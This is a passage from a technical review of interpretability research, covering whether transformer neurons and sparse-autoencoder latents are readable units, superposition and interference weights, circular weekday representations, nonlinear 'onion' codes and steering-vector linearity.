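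In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, either positive or negative. Most modern transformers use gated neurons, which multiply two weighted sums of the residual stream after passing one through a smooth relative of ReLU. Their activations can therefore be negative as well as positive, so a neuron can have a different job at each pole.

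Cammarata counted poles rather than neurons, so the 90% figure doesn't rule out the simplest and mildest form of superposition, in which two features have opposite directions on one neuron. A neuron that was positive for Korean text and negative for tax law, for example, would count as two clean poles. If a neuron's two poles were clean independently of each other, only about 81% of neurons would be clean at both.

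### Strong activations, weak activations and outputs

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides the measurements behind the Goodfire position for another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

The team set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. If the original loss were 2 nats (the unit of prediction loss with natural logarithms), it would rise by 0.058 nats, which is an increase of about 6% in perplexity. This is a reason to pay less attention to weak activations, where neurons tend to look most like they mix unrelated concepts.

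The team then traced the circuits behind each neuron's activations, meaning the earlier neurons that caused them and the later ones that used them. Activations with similar circuits form a "mode". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. One neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. This test differs from checking whether the passages that activate a neuron look alike, because a neuron can do the same computation in passages that seem unrelated.

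Finally, AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons, and the team tested them in three ways:

- A judge model used a description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the other passages were random text.
- A model simulated the neuron's activations token by token. Putting these values in place of the missing neuron repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
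- A model wrote new text to activate the neuron, and this text produced stronger activations than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Random text makes the first test easy, for the same reason that the label "stop" did well earlier. The simulation is harder to pass by luck because the predicted values have to work inside the model, but it covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues attribute most of a neuron's influence to roughly the top and bottom 3% of its range, and they accept that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic".

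Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to the residual stream rather than what activates them. Whatever activates a neuron, it can only add the same fixed vector, multiplied by its activation. They interpreted these vectors with a tool called the J-lens. Elie explains in *J-space, open models* that the tool nudges the residual stream at one layer and records how the final layer changes in response. The average response over many prompts shows which tokens a given vector makes more likely.

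One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on text about a password cracker and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is a typical polysemantic neuron if judged by its inputs, and an automated description of when it activates doesn't include the connection. In both cases the neuron adds the token "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

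They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the meaning stayed roughly the same across most layers. They studied facts as well, which seem hard to explain in terms of neurons because a model stores so many. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of which represented concepts related to the fact. A model can therefore store more facts than it has neurons by combining neurons for general concepts, without a separate feature for each fact. Twenty such neurons allow 1,140 different combinations of three.

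The J-lens describes a vector using tokens, so it would probably miss a role that no word expresses, such as the loop counter in Smith's example. It also doesn't settle whether the "John" neuron represents one concept or two, since the neuron activates for two unrelated reasons but has the same effect on the output.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers used individual neurons for safety work. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering the model with neurons worked about as well as trained methods and required no training.

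### Shares, counts and "one job"

The 92.2% figure comes from one model. In a reply to Goodfire, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The study fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token. In all four families of ordinary, or dense, models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number per token still rose:

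| Family | Sizes | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

In the largest Gemma 3 model, which has 62 layers, 286,000 neurons is about 4,600 per layer. The Gemma-2-2B SAE compared earlier with random baselines used about 160 latents per token, although its reconstruction also lost information. So neurons can be as sparse as latents on one grammatical task but far less sparse when they have to account for everything the model predicts.

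Neither the share nor the count shows whether a neuron has one meaning. A larger model may represent more information about each token and need more neurons to do so, and all of them could be readable. The count does show that even if every neuron were readable, a model's whole computation would be too long to read.

The study also corrects the original figure. Goodfire's experiment left out one expert that processes every token, and kept all of its neurons. With this expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together reduces the share needed to stay within the limit to 12%.

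The router can also make neurons look more selective than they are. If an expert received only text about biology, each of its neurons would seem to be about biology, whatever it computed. inneratom-ai found that neurons in experts look unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sends them. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. inneratom-ai hasn't yet repeated this check on the model that Goodfire used, where the effect may be smaller because the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

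The claim that 90% of poles have one job has not yet had a similar outside test, but inneratom-ai plans one. The result will depend heavily on what counts as one job, and Cammarata acknowledges that the figure changes with the definition of "one thing" and the threshold for weak activations. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. Its supposedly unrelated job turned out to be detecting that "boat" comes next, which the tool had missed because it looked only at earlier text. In small samples of strong activations, he estimates that closer to 97% of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures.

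"Not arbitrary" is a lenient standard. As a control, judges could look for a chain of plausible steps between passages from two different neurons. If they usually found one, the 90% would mean little. Watching a neuron during training is more convincing than devising an explanation afterwards, because the explanation requires "iy" to come before "diy", and that order can be checked.

Some researchers still find it useful to describe a neuron as having several meanings. *NeuronScope* (2026) sorts the text that strongly activates a neuron into groups, describes each group, and revises the descriptions by checking them against the neuron's activity. On three open language models, these descriptions predicted activity better than descriptions written in one pass. Some of the improvement may come from the revisions, but the result suggests that a single phrase often leaves out part of what a neuron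 responds to, even among the text that activates it strongly.

These standards also help explain why the median neuron scored zero in 2023. Bricken and colleagues included weak activations and graded whole neurons instead of poles. Their model also had only 512 neurons, while Qwen3-32B has well over a million. Mixed neurons in the small model are compatible with readable poles in the large one, but the newer results make it doubtful that the small model was typical.

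Another question is which texts the results cover. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) welcomes the Goodfire work but argues that an explanation should be judged by how well it works on unfamiliar input. A neuron's description should predict the model's behaviour better than someone could from the prompt alone. The proposed tests use gibberish, jailbreaks, tokens known to make models behave strangely, and prompts with random patterns that the model must learn as it reads. Safety researchers most want to anticipate unusual behaviour. The same objection applies to descriptions of SAE latents, so it doesn't favour either side.

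### Why the residual stream is different

These results all concern neurons inside MLP blocks. Most of the best-known SAEs, including those for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, work on the residual stream instead. The residual stream has no neurons, and its individual numbers have no special role, so researchers cannot interpret it one number at a time.

The residual stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in total, and each neuron writes its own vector into a stream with 4,096 dimensions. That is 112 neurons per dimension, not counting the attention blocks. Many neurons may write nearly the same vector, so the number of distinct features could be much smaller, but even a single layer has 3.5 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

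Three perfectly clean neurons and a stream with two dimensions are enough to show the consequence. Let the neurons detect Paris, jazz and snow, and let them write in these directions:

- Paris: (1, 0)
- jazz: (−0.5, 0.87)
- snow: (−0.5, −0.87)

Each neuron has one meaning, but the first number in the stream depends on all three. If Paris and jazz are both active at strength 1, the stream holds (0.5, 0.87). Reading it along the three directions gives 0.5 for Paris, 0.5 for jazz and −1 for snow, and a ReLU turns the −1 into zero. A later neuron can still detect which concepts are present, though each reading is half the concept's actual strength.

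An SAE trained on the residual stream would have real structure to find. Readable neurons therefore directly weaken the reason for training SAEs on MLP neurons, as Bricken and colleagues did, but they do much less to weaken the case for SAEs trained on the residual stream.

Supporters of neurons could reply that the model already has a dictionary for the stream, because the three directions are in its weights. For Llama, this dictionary would have nearly half a million entries. It would omit what attention moves between tokens, and later layers may also read combinations that no single neuron writes. But the model certainly uses the vectors in this dictionary, which we can't assume about an SAE's vectors.

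Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that a typical transformer compresses features in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. The claim applies to models at or near full capacity, because a network with spare capacity has no reason to compress anything. Linsefors gives four reasons: superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do, correcting the errors probably isn't worthwhile, and there is some direct evidence from a trained model.

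The previous example shows the first reason. A neuron that reads from a crowded stream picks up small errors, which its threshold can remove. If the neuron serves only one feature, its activation is then free of them, so they don't build up from layer to layer. Sharing the neuron among several features would make every layer add new errors instead of removing old ones.

The direct evidence comes from parameter decomposition, which divides a model's weights, instead of its activations, into simple parts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of it to a four-layer language model. Linsefors, a co-author, points out that the method found fewer active parts in the MLP blocks than there are neurons. The method allows more parts than a weight matrix has rows or columns, so it didn't force this result. But the model has only 67 million parameters.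 A part can also involve several neurons, so the neurons could still be polysemantic in the way that a rotation produces.

Superposition in neurons is possible. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compute absolute values, and these networks had more features than neurons and mixed features within neurons. But Linsefors claims that real transformers have better uses for their neurons.

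### Connections that do harm

If the residual stream is crowded, some parts of a model should influence each other without serving any function, as neighbouring features did in the toy model's pentagon. An earlier study on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread examined the weights that produce this influence, called "interference weights", in toy models. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, then found them in a trained transformer.

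Their model has one layer, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream with 256 dimensions. Each input token has some direct effect on the score of each possible next token, and the researchers call the strength of this effect a virtual weight. There are 4,096 × 4,096 virtual weights, or about 16.8 million. The vectors that tokens write to and read from the stream determine all of these weights but contain only about 2.1 million numbers, so the weights can't all be set independently.

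The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". Yet the largest virtual weight from "IN" makes "utions" more likely as the next token. "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make predictions there worse. Training would have had no reason to make the weight large if it could have set it independently of the others.

To find more such cases, the researchers gave virtual weights two measures. Helpfulness is how much the loss rises, on average, when one removes the weight. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse:

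effectiveness = ½ E[Var_p(a)]

Here a is the list of amounts the weight adds to each token's score, p gives the model's probabilities for those tokens, and E is the average over the text. For a weight that adds 2 to the score of one token, the value in a given context is ½ × 4 × p(1 − p), where p is that token's probability. This is 0.42 if the probability is 30%, and about 0.0002 if it is 0.01%. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if other parts of the model make its target very unlikely. The connection from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective connections from "IN".

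This is evidence for crowding that doesn't rely on any learned dictionary, because tokens are at both ends of the connection. Some overlap was unavoidable, since 4,096 tokens can't all have directions at right angles in 256 dimensions, but the overlaps didn't have to survive training as large connections that do harm. Larger models don't escape this pressure by being wider. Llama 3.1 8B has about 31 vocabulary tokens for each dimension of its residual stream, compared with 16 in this model.

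Turner and colleagues did use a learned dictionary for the MLP block. They considered its neurons polysemantic and replaced them with a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but predicts a block's output from its input. With all connections written out, the model grew from 2.9 million parameters to about 331 million virtual weights. Removing the least effective 70% of those weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07.

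They had hoped the remaining connections would be sparse enough to read, but there were still tens of millions. In a random sample, 48% of the weights were helpful on average, so a better way of spotting harmful ones wouldn't shrink the model much further. The researchers suspect that tokens and transcoder latents are the wrong units, and that the same model might look much simpler if described in terms of, say, languages and parts of speech.

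## Are concepts straight directions that add up?

An SAE can describe an activation only as a sum of directions, each multiplied by a number. Its latents can match the features in the residual stream only if the model also builds the stream as such a sum. Chris Olah, a co-author of "Toy Models of Superposition", explained this requirement in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He wrote that the toy-model paper had conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He considers the second claim much deeper and defines linearity by two properties.

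### Addition and scaling

The first property is composition as addition. A model represents the presence of a feature by adding that feature's vector, so it represents informal feedback as the vector for "feedback" plus the vector for "informal". This rules out a special vector for informal feedback that is unrelated to the other two, and it rules out vectors whose meanings change when they are added together.

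The second is intensity as scaling, which means that the length of a feature's vector represents how strong the feature is, or the model's confidence that it is present. If a text is only probably about a Monday, the vector for Monday should be shorter than if the text is certainly about one. A direction therefore can't mean "Monday" at length 1 and "Tuesday" at length 2. The imaginary neuron that had the value 1 for Korean text and 2 for HTTP requests breaks this rule.

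Two common techniques depend on concepts being straight directions that add up. A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a fixed weight and sums the results, for example to detect French text. If concepts do behave this way, the total rises linearly with the strength of "French" whatever else is active, provided the other directions barely overlap with the probe. Steering adds a vector to the residual stream. Adding the "French" vector should make the output more French and leave the rest of its content alone. Both techniques have worked many times, which would be surprising if models combined concepts in arbitrary ways.

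Each success tests only a small part of the claim, though. A yes-or-no probe shows that a flat boundary separates two groups of activations, but provides little evidence about length. A steering experiment tests one vector over a narrow range of lengths. Steering also fails for some behaviours. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that it works better when the differences between activations with and without the behaviour all point roughly the same way, and becomes unreliable when no coherent direction represents the behaviour. This is what we would expect if some concepts were linear and others weren't.

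### Days and months in a circle

The best-known evidence against one direction per concept came from SAEs. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need several dimensions and don't split into simpler ones. A feature for latitude and longitude might split because the two could vary independently, and a feature for dog breeds might split because no two breeds occur at once. They called a feature irreducible if no rotation separates it in either of these ways.

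To look for concepts that aren't single straight directions, researchers grouped SAE latents whose directions had high cosine similarity. They then reconstructed activations from one group at a time, with all other latents switched off, and plotted the results along the directions of greatest variation. In GPT-2, the plot for one group showed the seven days of the week around a circle in calendar order. Plots for two other groups showed the same pattern for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. On a measure of irreducibility, the groups for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

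The model might not use a pattern that appears in a plot, so the team tested the circles with calendar problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems, while Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. The team then found the plane in which the days form a circle, moved the activation from one day's position to another's, for example from Monday's to Thursday's, and set everything outside the plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. A plane found through the SAE's latents worked nearly as well. It still worked when the team reused it two layers earlier, where a plane fitted directly to the original layer's activations failed.

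Later layers therefore use the circle to identify which day the prompt mentioned. The team also called the circles the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks, which now looks doubtful. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how the closely related Llama 3.1 8B works out which month is six months after August. The model also represents the months in a circle, but it doesn't move around that circle to get the answer. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same machinery as for ordinary sums, and then converts 14 to February. The parts of the activation that do the adding repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, not every 12. Moving a month along the circle would change the answer in such a model too, because the sum would start from a different number. GPT-2 has the circles but can hardly do the calendar sums.

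### A ring or seven spokes

Olah proposed distinguishing a true multi-dimensional feature from a set of one-dimensional ones that happen to lie near each other by checking whether the points between them are meaningful. They would be if, for example, a model represented midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues found a hint of this in Mistral, where "very late on Monday" moved the model's representation of Monday towards Tuesday.

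*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested the idea more thoroughly in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a clock time to a sentence moved the day's position on the circle in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are between 44° and 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as much. Pushing an activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size along a direction for time of day, almost perpendicular to the plane of the circle, changed the predicted hour by one to two hours.

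They also moved activations around the ring in equal steps at layer 2. The model's predictions barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between, as if the model were switching between seven states. The team attributes the smooth changes found in earlier work to steering close to the output. Activations from ordinary web text didn't fill the gaps between days either. The words before a day shifted all seven positions together, and once the researchers subtracted this shift, the activations fell into seven clusters.

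Uncertainty about the day instead moved the activation towards the centre of the circle, in sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves". When the two days were equally likely, the activation was 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when the day was certain. This is close to Olah's example of intensity as scaling.

Adding vectors predicts the activations less well here. If the model represented an even choice between Monday and Wednesday as half of each vector, the sum would point at Tuesday, at 62% of full length. Instead, the activations stayed near one of the two named days. The model may not represent two possible days as two features that are both present, but a monitor that assumed it did would look for the activations in the wrong place.

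If the seven-spoke picture is right, the weekday circle is weaker evidence against one-dimensional features than it first seemed. Each spoke could be a feature with one direction and one meaning, and their neat arrangement would be the surprising part. But days have separate names, so they are unusually likely to have separate states. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour for future work, and they say nobody yet fully understands why models are less sensitive in some regions than in others.

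### An amendment and its cost

Even a continuous circle can be consistent with linearity. Olah points out that each point on it defines a ray from the centre. The feature gets stronger as the activation moves out along a ray, and the circle shrinks to a point as the strength falls to zero. Each ray has a fixed meaning, so a probe or steering vector for "Monday" would still work. He expects most interpretability research to adapt to such features with little change, whereas a failure of mathematical linearity would send researchers "back to the drawing board". Engels and colleagues similarly amend the superposition hypothesis to allow features with several dimensions. They treat an activation as a sum of these features, which lie in small subspaces almost perpendicular to one another.

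This argument defends linear representations well but SAE latents poorly. Olah says that no ray on a continuous circle is privileged, and that counting each ray as a feature would give infinitely many features. An SAE can represent only some of these rays, and which ones it represents reflects its training.

The seven days show how its objective chooses. Place them evenly on a circle of radius 1, so that neighbours are 51.4° apart. Latents can't be negative, so an SAE needs at least three directions to reach every point in the plane. All three dictionaries below reconstruct every day exactly:

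| Latents | Average number active | Average sparsity cost (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3, spaced 120° apart | 1.86 | 1.64 |
| 4, at right angles | 1.86 | 1.27 |
| 7, one for each day | 1 | 1 |

The largest dictionary has the lowest loss, so an SAE with spare latents will tend to learn seven. As with the clock hand, the latents' labels would not show that all seven lie in the same plane.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem for many curved concepts, or manifolds, including colours, ages, temperatures and years. It distinguishes three outcomes. In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the whole shape, as the three or four latents do above. In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch of the shape, as the seven do. In dilution, many latents overlap, and no small group accounts for the shape.

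The team proved that an SAE captures the shape if it reconstructs well, solves its sparse coding problem ideally, and has k dictionary directions that span the k-dimensional space containing the shape. The guarantee also requires the cosine between any two directions in the dictionary to be below 1/(2k − 1), which is 1/3 for a circle. Neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62, so the guarantee doesn't cover a dictionary with one latent for each day.

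Next they trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and kept only those that explained over 85% of the variance. Averaged over concepts and SAEs, reconstruction kept improving with many more latents than the shapes' dimensions would require, which the team classifies as dilution. When the concept was calendar years, some latents peaked every ten years, tracking the last digit, while others tracked the decade. The reconstruction loses nothing this way, but the shape is spread across a group of latents that researchers have to find.

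Researchers disagree about how to group latents. One researcher who worked on the weekday paper reported that grouping them by cosine similarity had worked and that grouping them by how often they are active together had not. Bhalla and colleagues found the opposite using the Ising model, a statistical model from physics that estimates whether two latents activate together more or less often than the rest of the dictionary would predict. This method grouped latents for days, colours and temperature correctly, while cosine similarity failed. The comparison used only three latents for each concept, and the teams studied different models, so it doesn't settle the disagreement. The method also found a group that nobody had looked for, about imprecise measurements in science. Bhalla and colleagues still call it a workaround, because latents with several roles make the statistics less clear.

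Bhalla and colleagues think that curved concepts explain several disappointing results with SAEs. Many sets of latents can cover the same curve equally well, so different training runs would find different sets. Raising a single latent would push an activation off the curve, which would make steering brittle. A label for one latent would describe only a fragment of the concept. They conclude that the fault often lies in reading latents as separate directions, not in the SAEs themselves. They may be right, but accepting their conclusion means abandoning the claim that each latent is a unit of meaning.

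### When overlap carries meaning

In 2024 Jake Mendel of Apollo Research argued that the geometry of real latents doesn't fit the toy model's account of superposition. Similar concepts have similar directions, and the directions for the days of the week are even arranged in order. If directions overlapped only because there are too many to keep apart, it shouldn't matter which ones lie close together.

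Mendel imagined an SAE with perfect reconstruction and perfect labels. Someone could use the labels to build a replacement for the activation space, with the same latents active on the same text but pointing in random, nearly perpendicular directions. The replacement would contain less information than the original, and a model could do less with it. Copying the SAE's decoder matrix as well would keep the original directions, but the matrix is a huge table of numbers that nobody understands, so it would explain no more than the model's own weights.

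He thought researchers might have to explain each arrangement separately, add a theory of arrangement to superposition, or replace superposition altogether. To show why replacement might be needed, he described a space in which the distance between two sentences is how much their meanings differ. A sentence about a blue boat would be near sentences about boats and sentences about blue things. An SAE might do well on the resulting clusters, although they would be a by-product of how the space is organised.

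Several people who replied to Mendel agreed that the simple picture was wrong but differed on how much that mattered. A researcher who co-wrote the weekday paper said that most groups of latents had shown no obvious geometry. He found only the days and months clearly interesting among about 2,000 groups in Mistral, though he allowed that the method might miss shapes that don't show up in flat plots. Mendel had suspected that researchers found circles because they already knew to look for them. Another commenter answered that a circle is the natural way to represent anything cyclical, so circles would turn up in many places anyway.

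The same commenter noted that someone could object to Mendel that the circles "just" show the overlaps between all pairs of directions, since those overlaps fix the whole arrangement apart from a rotation. But the commenter thought the superposition hypothesis makes a stronger claim, that only the total overlap matters and not which features share it, and considered that claim "pretty well falsified".

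Elhage and colleagues noticed in 2022 that correlated features distort the toy model's neat shapes and sometimes merge, and wrote that they were far from a full theory. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) supply part of that theory in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. Their main point is that overlap can help when features tend to occur together.

In the extreme case where "December" and "Christmas" always appear together, a network with one dimension for both can give each word a vector of length 0.71 in the same direction. When both words are present, the stored number is 1.41, and reading either word back gives 0.71 × 1.41 = 1, the correct value. Half of each reading is interference from the other word. The squared lengths of the two vectors add up to 1, instead of 2 for vectors of length 1, so the network can also use smaller weights. If either word appeared alone, both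 would read 0.5, but this matters little if it hardly ever happens.

The team trained a small network to compress lists of which words occur in passages of Wikipedia. The lists covered the 10,000 most common words after removing words such as "the". With 1,000 dimensions, the network placed the months in a circle, with "Christmas" near December. Words also formed clusters by topic, most clearly when the network had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights, as language model training usually does.

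Mendel's argument therefore doesn't refute superposition if one drops the assumption that features vary independently, but the arrangement still needs the explanation he asked for. The new account also makes the circles less informative about the model, because PCA on the word lists alone produces the same circle. A language model might arrange the months in a circle because of how people write about the year, regardless of how it later uses them.

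### When length carries meaning

Circles and clusters are more or less consistent with Olah's two properties. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found an encoding that violates the second. They trained gated recurrent networks, an older design that reads one token at a time and keeps a single running state, to repeat sequences of up to nine random symbols. The smallest networks stored each symbol's position in the length of its vector.

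In a made-up example, symbol A is (1, 0) and B is (0, 1), and the vectors in the first, second and third positions are scaled to lengths 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence B, A, A then adds up to (0.11, 1). The network outputs the symbol with the largest number, B, and subtracts it, which leaves (0.11, 0). It then outputs A and subtracts 0.1, which leaves (0.01, 0), so it outputs A again. The team calls this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next. A probe along A's direction returns 0.11, which mixes two positions, and no other direction separates them.

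The researchers tested each possible code by using it to edit the stored sequence. Here is how often the network then repeated the edited sequence correctly:

| Size of the state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate dimensions for each position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Separate dimensions for each pair of neighbours | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
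| Position stored as length | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Using vector length let the smallest networks store sequences with fewer directions. A linear code for thirty symbols in nine positions would need 270 directions, while the onion code needs only thirty. Larger networks had room for linear codes and used them. Edits based on vector length also worked in these larger networks, so a successful edit doesn't prove that a network uses the code the edit assumes.

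The onion code is a clear counterexample to the claim that networks learn only linear codes, but its relevance to language models is uncertain. It suits a network that reads its memory in a fixed order and feeds each answer back in. Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, but they suspect that transformers face a similar pressure, because a language model also has far more to represent than its residual stream has dimensions.

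### What each kind of SAE can separate

If concepts can differ in length or in number of dimensions, the design of the SAE matters. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show that common encoders perform a projection, meaning they compute a raw value for each latent and then replace the list of values with the nearest list that obeys some rule. ReLU allows no negative numbers, so (3, 2, −1) becomes (3, 2, 0). TopK also limits how many values can be above zero, so with k = 1 the same list becomes (3, 0, 0). JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged.

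The rule determines where a latent can be active, and so which arrangement of concepts the SAE suits:

| SAE | Where a latent is active | Arrangement it suits |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest |
| TopK | Where its raw value is among the k largest | Concepts differ in angle and all have the same number of dimensions |

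Suppose three concepts are represented by vectors that point in the same direction and have lengths 1, 2 and 3. A ReLU latent can pick out the longest by activating only above 2.5, or the shortest by activating only below 1.5, but it can't isolate the middle one because it has a single threshold. A TopK encoder without offsets can't separate any of them, because lengthening an activation multiplies every latent's raw value by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged.

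The team tested these limits on artificial data. In two dimensions, they made clusters at different distances from the centre and scored how well single latents identified them, with 1 for a perfect match. ReLU and JumpReLU reached 1 on an outer cluster but never passed 0.5 on an inner one that no flat boundary could separate. TopK was mediocre on both. They then made five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. With k = 8 it could handle only the smallest cluster, while a k large enough for all five would make it use far too many latents on the small ones.

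They also built an SAE, called SpaDE, that measures an activation's distance from learned reference points and can vary the number of active latents. It scored 1 on both clusters in two dimensions. On a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, it had a latent that matched each part of speech perfectly, while the scores of ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs varied by part of speech. The team doesn't present SpaDE as the best SAE in general. SpaDE relies on the assumption that distance separates concepts, and it may split them too finely.

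These experiments mostly used concepts that never occur together, whereas a token in real text usually has many features at once. They show what each SAE design can miss, but not how much it misses in a language model. They also imply that choosing the right SAE would require knowing how the model arranges its concepts, which is what the SAE was supposed to reveal.

### One vector, four tasks

In November 2026, *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) challenged Olah's two properties more directly, this time in ordinary language models. Hewitt used gradient descent to find a single steering vector that, at each of four lengths, steers the model towards a different task, such as writing with negative sentiment, and not towards the other three. This contradicts the property that scaling a vector changes the intensity of its concept. In a second experiment, two vectors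 each steered the model towards their own task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task, which contradicts the property that adding vectors combines their concepts.

A transformer can behave like this partly because most transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each block reads it. If the added vector is perpendicular to the stream, it turns the stream by about 6° when it is a tenth as long, 45° when it is equally long, and 72° when it is three times as long. Each angle can push different neurons over their thresholds, and gradient descent can adjust thousands of numbers until the effects match the chosen tasks.

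An obvious objection is that a vector optimised to have strange effects may not be a feature at all, just as an image designed to fool a classifier isn't a typical photograph. Hewitt anticipates this, but sees no reason to call an SAE's directions or the differences between average activations more natural. He argues that averages in a space with thousands of dimensions are odd too, and that optimised vectors steer better with less damage to the text. He thinks anyone who relies on naturalness should define it and show that the definition excludes his examples, though he accepts that such a definition may exist.

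SAEs don't readily provide a rule for deciding which vectors are natural. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla used SAEs to break steering vectors for 950 concepts, made with four methods for the model Gemma-2-2B-IT, into latents. If a vector contained the latent matching its concept, that latent should have been among the 20 strongest, but this happened at most 0.4% of the time, no better than chance. A rule that counted only vectors with the right latents as natural would therefore exclude nearly all of the vectors in that test. The vectors may not encode their concepts, or the latents may not, and the test doesn't show which.

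A better definition might refer to the activations that a model produces by itself. Olah's properties describe how a model represents things, and a vector that never occurs when the model processes ordinary text is weak evidence of that. One could check how often normal activations extend along Hewitt's vector to each of the four lengths, and whether the text then relates to the matching task. If so, the vector would be a real magnitude code in a language model. Otherwise, Hewitt's experiments would still matter for anyone who adds vectors to a model and assumes that doubling one only strengthens its effect. That assumption is false for some vectors, and nobody can reliably recognise them in advance.

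## Is there one true dictionary to find?

If latents are a model's own units, SAEs trained on that model should find the same ones regardless of the SAEs' size or random starting values. Leask and colleagues break this expectation into three requirements for what they call a canonical set of units. The set must be unique (no other set is equally good), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones). The chemical elements come close to meeting all three. Every laboratory finds the same elements, they make up all ordinary matter, and no chemical reaction breaks them down.

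### What a spare latent is worth

Smith's example of coloured shapes gives one reason to doubt that latents are atomic. The model represents colour and shape separately, but the sparsity penalty favours a single "blue square" latent with a value of 1.41 over separate "blue" and "square" latents whose values total 2.

Using that latent for something else might lower the loss more, though. Suppose that λ is 0.1, that the dictionary already covers every colour and shape, and that it has room for one more latent. If we ignore the penalty's pull towards zero, a "blue square" latent lowers the loss by 0.1 × (2 − 1.41), or 0.059, on each blue square. Now suppose that some shapes are also striped and the dictionary has no latent for stripes, which leaves a squared error of 1 on each striped shape. A latent for stripes would replace that error with a penalty of 0.1, lowering the loss by 0.9. It would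 therefore lower the total loss more than the "blue square" latent unless blue squares were more than 15 times as common as striped shapes. As a dictionary grows, the features it still lacks become rarer, and at some point a latent for a combination of common features lowers the total loss more than a latent for a missing feature. There may therefore be no dictionary size at which an SAE captures every feature without also learning combinations.

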